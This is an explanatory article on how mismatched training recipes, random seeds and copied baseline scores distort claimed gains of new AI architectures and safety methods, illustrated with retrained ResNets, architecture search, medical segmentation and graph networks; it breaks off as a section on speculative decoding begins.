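# How differences in training recipes distort comparisons of AI architectures and safety methods

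## What a comparison between two trained models measures

Researchers who propose a new neural network design, or a new method for making models safer, usually support it with a comparison. They score the new model on a test, find a score for an older model or method, called the baseline, and report the difference as the gain. The difference measures the merit of the new idea only if the two models differ in that idea alone, and often they don't. The new model may also have had more data, a longer training run or better-chosen settings, any of which can raise a score. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) describes how image recognition researchers introduce a new architecture together with less publicized changes in training, and sometimes compare the result with an older architecture whose training is out of date.

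### Architecture, recipe and seed

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of arithmetic. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what each one computes, and how they connect. It leaves the values of a large set of numbers, called weights, unspecified. Training sets these values by showing the network examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors.

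The training recipe is everything about how a model is trained other than its architecture. It includes the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights), the learning rate (how big those changes are), and the schedule by which the learning rate rises or falls during training. It also includes regularization (techniques that discourage the network from memorizing its examples), the data, any data augmentation (such as cropped or recoloured copies of images), and the length of training.

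A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or a search program picks, whereas training finds the weights. The number of layers belongs to the architecture, and the learning rate belongs to the recipe. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. If the experimenter wants to know whether more layers lower the error, the number of layers is the "scientific" hyperparameter. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter because its best value generally depends on the architecture, so a fair test has to tune it separately for each number of layers. The experimenter holds the "fixed" hyperparameters constant, and the conclusion may fail at other values.

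A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, which determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Runs with the same architecture and recipe but different seeds end with slightly different scores. The spread of those scores is the noise floor, and a gain smaller than that may be due only to the choice of seeds.

### The formula

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, a paper that retrained the old image classifier ResNet-50 with newer recipes, put all this in one line:

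accuracy(model) = f(A, T, N)

A is the architecture, T is the training setting with its hyperparameters, and N is the measurement noise. Wightman and his co-authors count in N both the variation between seeds and the overfitting that comes from picking the best result over many settings. Suppose a team trains one model with ten seeds and reports the best run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, though the model has not improved. In a hyperparameter search, part of the winner's lead can likewise be luck. Their remedies are to report the spread over several seeds and to test on a second dataset that was not used to pick the winner. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) adds a related hazard, that a single run can produce a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that scores well by chance.

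If every score were an average over many seeds, with no selection among them, N would drop out and leave f(A, T). Nobody can write down an expression for f, so the only way to find its value for a given A and T is to train that model and test it. The formula therefore can't predict a score, but it helps readers track which variables changed between two scores.

### Splitting a reported gain

Call the old architecture and its recipe A₁ and T₁, the new ones A₂ and T₂. The reported gain is

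G = f(A₂, T₂) − f(A₁, T₁)

and both letters have changed. To see how much belongs to each, imagine one more training run, the new architecture with the old recipe, then add and subtract its score:

G = [f(A₂, T₁) − f(A₁, T₁)] + [f(A₂, T₂) − f(A₂, T₁)]

The first bracket is the architecture's effect under the old recipe. The second is the recipe's effect on the new architecture. But the imagined run could just as well be the old architecture with the new recipe, which gives

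G = [f(A₂, T₂) − f(A₁, T₂)] + [f(A₁, T₂) − f(A₁, T₁)]

Both lines are exact, and they can disagree. Some invented scores make the point:

| | Old recipe T₁ | New recipe T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture A₁ | 70 | 75 |
| New architecture A₂ | 69 | 78 |

The reported gain is 78 − 70 = 8 points. Under the old recipe (left column), the new architecture scores one point lower than the old one, so the change of recipe accounts for nine points. Under the new recipe (right column), the new architecture scores three points higher, so the change of recipe accounts for five. Which architecture is better therefore depends on the recipe. Real models could easily behave like this, for example if the new architecture needs strong regularization and only the new recipe provides it.

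The two answers differ by the interaction, f(A₂, T₂) − f(A₁, T₂) − f(A₂, T₁) + f(A₁, T₁), which here is 78 − 75 − 69 + 70 = 4. When the interaction is zero, the two splits agree, so it doesn't matter which of the two recipes is used for the comparison.

Economists encountered this problem decades ago with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap between two groups, say in wages, into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in how the outcome depends on those characteristics. The result varies with the group used as the reference. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that this choice can reverse the sign of a part. They also argue against averaging the results. In the table above, averaging −1 and +3 gives +1, which hides the fact that the two values have opposite signs.

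Another option is to report three parts. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a version with a separate effect for each factor plus their interaction. For the invented scores, this gives −1 for the architecture, +5 for the recipe and +4 for the interaction. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defends this approach using the example of instant coffee. Neither powder nor water makes the drink alone, so a two-part split credits whichever was added last, while the three-part version keeps the joint credit separate. However, the three numbers still depend on which model is the baseline. The figures above start from the old model. Starting from the new one gives +3 for the architecture, +9 for the recipe and −4 for the interaction.

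Quintero and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one reference group, but the choice seems easier for architectures. An engineer who must pick a design today will train it with today's recipe, so the right-hand column is relevant to the decision, while the left-hand column is mostly of historical interest. Labour economists have to estimate the missing cells with a regression, but a machine learning laboratory can fill them by training the missing models, if it can pay for the runs.

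*Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (2022) instead averages a method's effect over many combinations of the other components. The result is an average effect in a population of systems, so the reader has to accept that population as the relevant one.

### Confounding

A typical paper reports only two of the four scores, the 70 and the 78. Those two scores are not enough to recover either split. The architecture might have added eight points, added nothing, or subtracted three, with the recipe accounting for the rest. The recipe is a confounder because it differs between the two models and also affects the score, so the reported gain mixes its effect with the architecture's.

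König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, state the same idea in the language of causal inference. They define the effect of a change a on an outcome y as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

which is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, everything else in ψ staying the same. Their ψ, which they also call the training recipe, is wider than T, since it includes the architecture and the seeds. When the change is a new architecture, τ becomes f(A₂, T) − f(A₁, T), with a single T on both sides. The usual reported gain does not have that form.

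König and colleagues point to calendar time as a common cause of changes in architecture (A) and training (T). Newer models have newer architectures and training data that developers increasingly match to the benchmark tasks. A comparison across several years therefore also includes several years of change in training data.

Differences in training recipes can exaggerate a gain or hide one. They hide a real gain when the baseline has had years of tuning and the new method only a first attempt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control because a weak baseline makes a mediocre method look better, and an unfair one can make a good method look poor. Confounding is a flaw in the design of a comparison, and more training runs can fix it. An interaction, in which the difference between the models depends on the recipe, is a property of the models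 themselves, so the full table of results reveals it but cannot remove it.

A confounded comparison can still show that two complete systems behave differently. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) discusses a speed test that showed this but changed both the model and the software that ran it, so the test gave no estimate of the architecture's effect. The result may be enough for a customer choosing between the two systems, but a researcher deciding which design to build on needs that estimate.

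### Four kinds of baseline

How far a reported gain can be trusted depends largely on where the baseline's score came from.

A copied baseline is a score taken from an earlier paper or a table. Wightman and colleagues remark that most papers on architectures compare their results with older published ones, whose recipes may have been weaker. Copying also brings in an error for which the formula has no letter, because the earlier laboratory may have measured differently. Write g for its way of measuring. The paper then reports

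f(A₂, T₂) − g(A₁, T₁) = G + [f(A₁, T₁) − g(A₁, T₁)]

and the bracket compares the old model with itself. With language models there are many ways for it to differ from zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists settings that move a score while the model stays the same, among them the length allowed for an answer, the choice between sampling words and always taking the likeliest, and the strictness of the program that extracts the final answer. Its rule is to run both models through the identical evaluation.

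Researchers who follow that rule by re-evaluating a released model without retraining it have a re-scored baseline. This removes the bracket but leaves G, in which architecture and recipe are still mixed. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about drafters, small models that propose words for a larger model to check. Rerunning competitors' released drafters under common conditions does not remove the mismatch in training data. The paper advises reporting re-scored and retrained results separately because they measure different things.

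A retrained baseline is one that the researchers train again with the same data and recipe as the new method. The difference is then f(A₂, T) − f(A₁, T), the architecture's effect under one recipe, without the confound of different recipes. A shared recipe is one fixed recipe applied to every method in a comparison. Wightman and colleagues warn that the best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so the choice of T can still favour one side. Using the original code and settings is not enough either. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) observes that rerunning old code can reproduce the old score without showing that anyone had set the method up properly.

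Researchers can deal with this by tuning the baseline's settings with the same effort they gave the new method. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) calls for authors to do this and to report the final settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that they also report the tuning budget, either as the number of settings tried or the compute spent. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, requires researchers to describe how they trained and optimized the baselines.

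The target of such a search is what Wightman and colleagues write as T*(A), the best possible recipe for architecture A. The comparison becomes

f(A₂, T*(A₂)) − f(A₁, T*(A₁))

The recipes differ again, but the same rule was used to choose both, so the original fault does not return. The difference in recipe follows from the difference in architecture and gives neither model an unrelated advantage.

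No one reaches T*(A) in practice, as Wightman and colleagues admit. According to Google's guide, each further nuisance hyperparameter raises the risk of not tuning thoroughly enough, and *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* suggests that many searches leave out settings nobody thought to vary. Researchers who put equal effort into tuning two methods may still tune one more skillfully, because a method's inventors know where to look for its good settings and may know much less about a rival's. Tuning also lets some luck back into both sides' results through N. Only repeated runs and a fresh test set deal with that, whichever kind of baseline the researchers use.

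### The same formula for safety methods

For a safety method, A is the method itself, such as a way of training a model on human preferences or of making it forget dangerous knowledge. T includes the base model (the pretrained model to which researchers apply the method), the safety data and the hyperparameters. The score might be the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful response. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides what counts as harmful. The judge is part of the measuring procedure, so a copied safety score depends on someone else's judge. If the test involves an attacker, the attacker's settings and budget also have to match.

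The base model is especially important to account for, because it reflects an entire earlier training recipe. Fine-tuning can likewise distort a comparison of architectures, so *Physics of Language Models* scores its models before any fine-tuning. A difference found afterwards could come from the fine-tuning data or objectives.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) illustrates how much a comparison has to hold fixed. All its experiments start from the same base model, LLaMA-7B, and draw their training data from a common mixture of instruction and safety examples. Two of the methods also share a reward model, a second network that scores answers. One method trains the language model to produce answers that score higher, and the other generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

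*SafeGene* (2026) uses the same starting models, 9,000 task examples and judge for every method, and the same 3,000 safety examples for every method that needs them. However, it takes the baselines' hyperparameters from the original papers or official code rather than tuning them for the models it tests. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) uses the same learning rate, batch size and training length for every method and averages three runs, but these shared settings may suit some methods better than others.

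*ThinkSafe* (2026) took the opposite approach and kept each baseline in its original training configuration, so the number of training examples differed between methods. It then added a comparison that retrained one baseline, SafePath, on ThinkSafe's prompts. Matching the answers as well would have turned one method into the other, because ThinkSafe trains a model on safety answers that the model itself has written. The data therefore belong partly to T and partly to A, and interpreting the comparison requires first deciding which parts count as which.

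## Older networks retrained with newer recipes

Several teams have measured how much a recipe contributes by retraining old architectures with newer recipes. They usually chose ResNet-50, an image classifier that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have used it as a baseline for new architectures ever since. Its 50 layers form blocks, and each block adds its input to its output. This addition, called a residual connection, makes deep networks easier to train.

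The standard test is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 more for testing. ImageNet accuracy here means the share of test photographs that a model puts in the right category with its first answer.

### ResNet-50 from 75.3% to 80.4%

ResNet-50 reached 75.3% with the 2015 recipe and 76.1% in the version from PyTorch, a widely used software library. The improvement may not come entirely from training, because the PyTorch version also moves a stride (a setting that makes a filter skip positions in the image) from one layer of a block to another. By 2021, published scores for ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, so baselines copied from different sources could differ by more than four points.

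Wightman and colleagues then searched for the best recipe they could find. Their longest one, A1, reached 80.4% with exactly the PyTorch architecture.

| | PyTorch recipe | A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs (passes through the training images) | 90 | 600 |
| Images per update | 256 | 2,048 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | LAMB |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by ten every 30 epochs | 0.005, falling along a cosine curve |
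| Loss | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Augmentation | Cropping, flipping | Also RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, repeated augmentation |
| Regularization | Weight decay | Also label smoothing, stochastic depth |
| Accuracy | 76.1% | 80.4% |

The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions to an image, Mixup blends two images into one, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another. Ordinary cross-entropy uses probabilities that sum to one across all categories. The binary version scores each category separately as present or absent, so a blend of a dog and a car can count fully as both. Repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of the same image into one batch. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the right answer slightly below one. During training, weight decay pulls the weights toward zero and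 stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers.

With A1, the network processes more than six times as many images as with the old recipe, but it gets fewer updates (375,000 against 450,000) because the batches are larger. Training length does not explain the whole gain, since A3, a shorter recipe from the same paper, runs for 100 epochs on smaller images and still reaches 78.1%, two points above the PyTorch score.

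Wightman and colleagues also changed how they crop the test images, which is a change in measurement rather than training. Over ten seeds, this moved the A1 average by only 0.06 points. The learning rate had a much larger effect in tests with A2, their 300-epoch recipe, where lowering it from 0.005 to 0.002 cut accuracy from 79.85% to 78.24%. Training a baseline at the lower rate would have skewed a comparison by 1.6 points in favor of a rival architecture.

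### What happened to the published leads

Researchers have claimed that many architectures beat ResNet-50, and Wightman and colleagues trained several of these with their own recipes. Three are close relatives of ResNet-50. SE-ResNet-50 adds a small unit that strengthens or weakens each feature channel according to that channel's average over the whole image. ResNeXt-50 splits the filters in each block into parallel groups. ResNet-50-D changes the first layers and how the network shrinks the image as it passes through.

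Their published scores were 76.7%, 77.6% and 79.3%, which are 0.6, 1.5 and 3.2 points above ResNet-50's 76.1%. Under A1, the three networks scored 80.0%, 80.5% and 80.7%, but ResNet-50 scored 80.4%. The table shows the leads under each recipe.

| Lead over ResNet-50, in points | Published | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
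| ResNet-50-D | +3.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Some of these leads could be due to the choice of random seed. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 under A2 with 100 different seeds, and accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a mean of 79.72% and a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If other architectures vary by the same amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. A smaller test under A1, with ten seeds, gave a standard deviation of 0.14 points for single runs, or about 0.2 for a difference. ResNeXt-50's lead of 0.1 points under A1 is half of that 0.2, and ResNet-50-D's lead of 0.3 is one and a half times as large.

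The ResNet-50 run in the comparison also scored slightly above average under A1, at 80.38% against a mean of 80.24% over ten seeds. Using the mean instead changes the three A1 leads to roughly −0.2, +0.3 and +0.5 percentage points. The rivals had only one run each, so it is unclear whether their scores were also above average.

A bigger problem with reading the A1 column as the true merit of these designs is that Wightman and colleagues tuned A1 for ResNet-50 and applied it to the others without adjustment. When they strengthened the regularization for ResNet-152, a deeper relative, its accuracy rose from 81.8% under A2 to 82.4%, a gain of 0.6 points, which is larger than any of the A1 leads in the table. They also found that the ranking of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, can reverse depending on which model's recipe both use. The retraining therefore shows that the published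 leads were a poor guide, but not that the three designs are worthless.

The leads probably shrank for different reasons. For ResNet-50-D, Bello and colleagues note that the original work introduced the new design together with label smoothing and Mixup, so some of the three-point lead came from the recipe. The cause is less obvious for ResNeXt-50, whose lead fell from 1.5 to 0.1 even though both older scores come from PyTorch's own collection of models, which were probably trained with similar recipes. Better training may provide some of the same benefit as the better architecture, which would make this an interaction rather than a confound.

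### Two more recipes

Other teams also improved older networks with new recipes in the same period. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes how the library's developers raised the same network's accuracy from 76.13% to 80.86%. Their recipe shares several ingredients with A1, including the 600 epochs, but keeps the old SGD optimizer. They tried more complex optimizers and saw no significant benefit, so A1's switch to LAMB seems unlikely to explain its gains.

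PyTorch lists a gain for each step, and the largest is 1.8 points for longer training. The developers warn that this figure is misleading, because the old recipe would have gained much less from extra epochs without the stronger augmentation and better learning rates added in earlier steps. They call the sequence an idealized version of a search that involved a lot of backtracking. Most of the scores are also the best of three runs, and 0.22 points came from resizing the test images after training, but these caveats don't cast doubt on the overall gain of more than four points.

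ResNeXt-50 scored 81.20% with this recipe, 0.34 points higher than ResNet-50. The developers had again tuned the recipe on ResNet-50, and they say the other models could improve with small adjustments.

In *FBNetV3*, Dai, Wan and colleagues (2020) avoided that bias, though this was not their aim. They wrote a program to search for training recipes and ran it on FBNetV2-L3, a compact network that an earlier automated search had designed. The program could choose between two optimizers and vary the learning rate, weight decay, Mixup and several other settings. The recipe it found raised FBNetV2-L3's accuracy from 79.1% to 79.9%. They then used the same recipe on older networks it had not been tuned for.

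| | Original recipe | Searched recipe |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | 82.6 |

The retrained ResNet-50 beats the old score of ResNet-152, a network with three times as many layers. A paper that presented the retrained 50-layer network as a new architecture and compared it with ResNet-152's published score would have credited the architecture with a gain that came from training. The retrained ResNeXt-101 also scored higher than the 82.2% of an identical network trained on a billion extra images.

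Dai and colleagues also report a case where the recipe changes how two networks compare. They enlarged ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50, by making one version wider and another deeper. Under one recipe the wider version scored 70.8% and the deeper one 70.7%, a difference too small to mean much. Under another, the deeper version led by half a point, 73.8% to 73.3%.

A second test used two networks from the FBNetV3 search, FBNetV3-B and the larger FBNetV3-E, for which the search had found separate recipes. Swapping the recipes lowered the smaller network's accuracy by 1.3 points and the larger one's by 0.5. The larger network led by 1.5 points when each network used its own recipe, by 1.0 when both used the smaller network's recipe, and by 2.8 when both used the larger network's recipe.

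The same paper's main comparison has the weakness that these experiments expose, because it compares the new FBNetV3 networks with scores copied from the original publications. The largest one, FBNetV3-G, scored 80.9% with plain training and 82.8% with weight averaging and distillation, in which a network also learns from the outputs of another trained network. The copied score of the closest competing network, EfficientNet-B4, was 82.9%. Dai and colleagues discuss the training tricks in an appendix, but a reader who sees only the main table cannot tell how much of the result is due to the architecture.

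### Why adding new ingredients to an old baseline can fail

Bello and colleagues added changes to a 200-layer ResNet one at a time, averaging two runs for each. Their table is useful because it includes the changes that made the results worse.

| Change added | Effect in points | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-200, 90 epochs) | | 79.0% |
| Cosine learning rate schedule | +0.3 | 79.3% |
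| 350 epochs | −0.5 | 78.8% |
| Averaging of the weights over training | +0.3 | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing | +1.3 | 80.4% |
| Stochastic depth | +0.2 | 80.6% |
| RandAugment | +0.4 | 81.0% |
| Dropout | −0.3 | 80.7% |
| Lower weight decay | +1.5 | 82.2% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation units | +0.7 | 82.9% |
| ResNet-D changes | +0.5 | 83.4% |

Training changes alone add 3.2 points. The last two rows are the architectural changes from SE-ResNet-50 and ResNet-50-D, which together add 1.2 points. Training therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total gain.

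Nearly quadrupling the number of epochs lowered accuracy because the network, without enough regularization, began to memorize its training images. This result supports the PyTorch developers' warning about long training. The extra epochs improved accuracy only after the network had enough regularization.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them, also hurt performance at first. Bello and colleagues traced the problem to weight decay. Dropout and weight decay are both forms of regularization, and combined with label smoothing, stochastic depth and RandAugment, they regularized the network too much. Lowering the weight decay fixed this and gave the largest gain in the table.

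They checked the explanation on ResNet-50, using images held out from the training set (where scores run higher). With RandAugment, label smoothing and the usual weight decay, adding dropout reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 82.2%. With the lower weight decay, it increased accuracy from 82.3% to 82.7%. But the lower weight decay is not always better, since it reduced accuracy by one percentage point on a network trained without any of these techniques.

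Suppose a researcher tries to modernize a baseline by adding dropout to an old network, then removes it because the score falls. The researcher has done an honest test but still ends up with a weak baseline.

### Image architectures that kept an advantage

Some architectural gains survived retraining, most clearly the gain from depth. In the older scores, ResNet-101 leads ResNet-50 by 1.3 points and ResNet-152 leads it by 2.2. Those leads are 1.1 and 1.6 points under A1, 1.0 and 1.4 under PyTorch's recipe, and 2.0 and 2.7 under the recipe from Dai and colleagues. The size of the advantage varies, but deeper networks score higher under all three recipes.

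RegNetY-4GF comes from a family of networks that researchers designed by comparing large populations of candidates. It needs about as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-50 and has fewer weights. Its published lead over ResNet-50 was 3.3 points, and it still leads by 1.1 points under A1, a recipe tuned for ResNet-50. The remaining lead is several times the noise floor, and tuning the recipe for RegNetY-4GF could only help that network.

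EfficientNet-B2 and ResNet-50 both score 80.4% under A1, but EfficientNet-B2 has only 9.2 million weights to ResNet-50's 25.6 million and does about a quarter of the arithmetic. It is still slower, processing about 1,790 images a second to ResNet-50's 2,540 on the graphics processor that Wightman and colleagues used. Similarly, Bello and colleagues' improved ResNets ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets of similar accuracy on Google's chips. Their comparison is fairly strong because they closely matched EfficientNet's training and reran the smaller EfficientNets with their own augmentation method. Which architecture is better therefore depends on whether memory or speed is the constraint.

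Squeeze-and-excitation is harder to judge. Bello and colleagues found that it added 0.7 points to ResNet-200, while in another study its effect on ResNet-50 ranged from −1.1 to +0.3 depending on the recipe. The studies differ in both network depth and training, so we can't tell which explains the different results, and I would not generalize from either one.

### Automated architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program replaces the human designer by trying many architectures and keeping the best. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) tested eight such methods on five image datasets. Each method has its own training protocol and a search space, which is the set of architectures it can choose from. Either could produce a high final score even if the search contributed nothing.

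As a control, they drew eight architectures at random from each method's search space and trained them with that method's own protocol. They also ran each search eight times, trained the resulting architectures the same way, and compared the averages. The searched architectures were usually only slightly better, and in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset they were worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories on which most of these methods had been developed, the best search method beat random choice by 0.69 percentage points.

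Yang and colleagues then reversed the experiment by taking eight random architectures from the search space of DARTS, a popular architecture search method. They trained these on CIFAR-10 with ten protocols, ranging from a plain one to one with every trick in recent use. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the plainest and most elaborate protocols. The best random architecture reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

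Not all of the three points come from the recipe in the sense used here, because the elaborate protocol also gave the networks more channels, which changes the architecture. But every method could have added channels without a search, so the criticism of the search methods stands.

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space under one protocol, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, the two rankings agreed only moderately (a Kendall correlation of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). With candidates this similar, a search can pick a winner that would have ranked in the middle under another seed. These results come from a narrow search space that experts had already filled with good designs, so they are much weaker evidence about architectures that differ as widely as AlexNet and ResNet.

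### Medical image segmentation

Image classification is an unusually crowded field, so the pattern is worth checking in others, such as medical segmentation, where a model marks which parts of a three-dimensional scan belong to an organ or a tumour. The standard architecture is the U-Net, a convolutional network, which builds its output from small filters that slide across the scan. In 2018 a German group released nnU-Net, a framework that configures a U-Net automatically for each new dataset. Many later papers claimed to beat it with transformers, whose attention operation lets distant parts of an input influence one another directly, or with Mamba, a newer design for long sequences.

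In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained 19 configurations, all but one from scratch, on six datasets. Each training run had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor. They scored each configuration by five-fold cross-validation, training it five times and holding out a different fifth of the scans each time. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's marking and the reference marking, with 100 as a perfect match. These are some of the results on the three datasets they consider most suitable for comparing methods.

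| | Type | Kidney tumours (KiTS) | Abdominal organs (AMOS) | Heart (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | Convolutional | 86.04 | 88.64 | 91.54 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc XL | Convolutional | 88.67 | 89.68 | 91.48 |
| MedNeXt L k3 | Convolutional | 88.25 | 89.62 | 92.65 |
| CoTr | Transformer hybrid | 84.59 | 88.02 | 90.56 |
| SwinUNETRV2 | Transformer | 84.14 | 86.24 | 92.01 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 75.85 | 81.55 | 92.40 |

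Isensee and colleagues conclude that the transformers fail to match the original nnU-Net. Most of their results support this, but SwinUNETRV2 and nnFormer both beat nnU-Net on the heart dataset.

The most convincing experiment by Isensee and colleagues concerns U-Mamba, which adds Mamba layers to a U-Net. The original publication had not tested the same network with those layers switched off. When they ran that test, the scores barely changed. On kidney tumours, the network scored 86.22 with Mamba layers in the middle and 85.98 without them. On the heart dataset, it scored 91.79 with them and 91.89 without. They attribute the gain in the original paper to residual connections, which U-Mamba had and its baseline lacked. Matching the training recipes would not have revealed this confounder, because it was a second architectural change.

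Training and configuration can still change scores greatly in this field. SwinUNETR, the predecessor of SwinUNETRV2, scored 81.27 on kidney tumours in the nnU-Net framework but 52.82 in a rival framework, Auto3DSeg, even though the Auto3DSeg version was the only configuration that started from pretrained weights. More computing also helps. A medium version of the newer nnU-Net, which trains for 12 hours, scored 86.79 on that dataset, and the extra-large version in the table trains for 66 hours. Comparing a large new model with the original nnU-Net, which trains for nine hours, gives the new model a similar advantage.

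MedNeXt, a convolutional network with some ideas borrowed from transformers, performed best on five of the six datasets, but part of its lead came from how the scans were prepared. Before training, the software resamples each scan to a chosen spacing between measured points, and MedNeXt used equal spacing in all three directions. When Isensee and colleagues gave the large version of nnU-Net the same spacing on the heart data, its score rose from 91.69 to 92.64, compared with MedNeXt's 92.65. On BTCV, a set of 30 abdominal scans, equal spacing closed only about half of the gap. BTCV is also poorly suited to detecting small differences, because a single method's scores varied more between folds than the average scores varied between methods.

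Some caution is warranted because Isensee and several co-authors developed nnU-Net, and some of them also worked on MedNeXt. The team also did not run an equal hyperparameter search for every method. They used automatic configuration where a method had it and otherwise the settings its authors had supplied, lowering the learning rate if training failed. They argue, fairly, that manual tuning is error-prone even with equal budgets, but nnFormer's ten-point deficit on kidney tumours might partly reflect settings that nobody had adapted to that dataset. Training from scratch may also hold transformers back. Isensee and colleagues say that larger datasets and pretraining could change the results, and pretraining did raise the convolutional network STU-Net L from 85.84 to 88.32 on kidney tumours.

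### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, such as the users of a social network and their friendships. In node classification, a model predicts a category for each node. Classic graph neural networks do this by passing information between linked nodes, layer by layer. Graph transformers add attention between distant nodes, and their inventors reported large improvements.

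In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) tuned three classic networks (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) on 18 datasets. They searched over the learning rate, dropout, width, number of layers, and whether to use normalization and residual connections. They also retrained the transformers with the same search space, plus settings specific to each transformer, so their study comes closer than the segmentation study to tuning both sides. On 17 of the 18 datasets, a classic network had the best average score over five runs.

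The change is easiest to see on pokec, a social network with 1.6 million users.

| Accuracy on pokec | Copied score | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.45 | 86.33 |
| GraphSAGE | 75.63 | 85.97 |
| GAT | 72.23 | 86.19 |
| SGFormer (transformer) | 73.76 | 82.44 |
| Polynormer (transformer) | 86.10 | 86.06 |

Polynormer leads GCN by more than ten points in the copied scores, but GCN is slightly ahead after retraining. Polynormer's score hardly changed, which suggests that its inventors had already tuned it well. SGFormer gained almost nine points, so the older networks were not the only ones that had been undertuned.

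Luo and colleagues describe all these changes as hyperparameter tuning, but residual connections and the number of layers are part of the architecture, and in some cases they explain most of the improvement. On Roman-Empire, a dataset of words from a Wikipedia article, GCN's accuracy rose from 73.69%, a figure copied from earlier work, to 91.27%. Removing the residual connections lowered it to 74.84%. This was the one dataset where a transformer stayed ahead, with Polynormer at 92.66%. The result still undercuts the claim that node classification needs attention between distant nodes, because a network without it did nearly as well. But since the gain depended on residual connections, the result does not show that the old GCN only needed better training.

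Several of the 17 first places were also won very narrowly. On a dataset of question-and-answer users, GCN scored 79.02 and Polynormer 78.94, with standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.78 over the five runs. That result is more accurately called a tie, but even a tie is a large change from the copied scores, where GCN had 76.09 and trailed the transformers.

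## Copied scores and released models as baselines

The copied score for GCN on pokec was almost 11 points below what the network reached after tuning, but copying it avoided retraining, which can take days. Wightman and colleagues needed 110 hours on four graphics processors to train ResNet-50 once with their longest recipe, and 15 hours with their shortest. Comparing a new design with ten older ones, each over several seeds, takes dozens of training runs.

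Copying a score avoids the cost of retraining the old model. It also lets readers compare results from many years, if every paper uses the same score for that model. The model's inventors presumably trained it carefully, whereas a competitor might retrain it badly. Re-scoring a released model offers a similar safeguard, since anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test. These are reasonable grounds for using either shortcut, but both can leave large errors in a comparison.

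### One network, five published scores

A new architecture's apparent gain over ResNet-50 can depend heavily on which paper a researcher cites for the ResNet-50 score. Wightman and colleagues collected five earlier recipes for the unmodified network, all of which trained and tested it on images of the same size. FixRes, DeiT and FAMS are their labels for recipes from papers published after the original ResNet paper. The last column compares each score with that of a hypothetical new architecture that reaches 79.0%.

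| Recipe | Epochs | ResNet-50 accuracy | Apparent gain of the new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2015) | 90 | 75.3% | +3.7 |
| PyTorch | 90 | 76.1% | +2.9 |
| FixRes | 120 | 77.0% | +2.0 |
| DeiT | 300 | 78.4% | +0.6 |
| FAMS | 400 | 79.5% | −0.5 |

The published scores range from 75.2% to 79.5%, a spread about 40 times the standard deviation between seeds. Each score can still be accurate for its own recipe. The inventor of the new architecture could cite the 2015 paper in good faith, as the original source of ResNet-50, and would then report the largest gain in the table. Citing the best published score would be fairer but still not enough, because the same network later reached 80.4%.

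Researchers measure ImageNet accuracy in much the same way across papers, but language model scores can also differ because laboratories measure them differently.

### Speculative decoding at three stages

A large language model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In speculative decoding, a small drafter model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model, called the target, checks them all in one pass. The check is designed to keep the probabilities of the text the same as if the target had written it alone. The target accepts more guesses from a better drafter, which saves time if the drafter is also quick.

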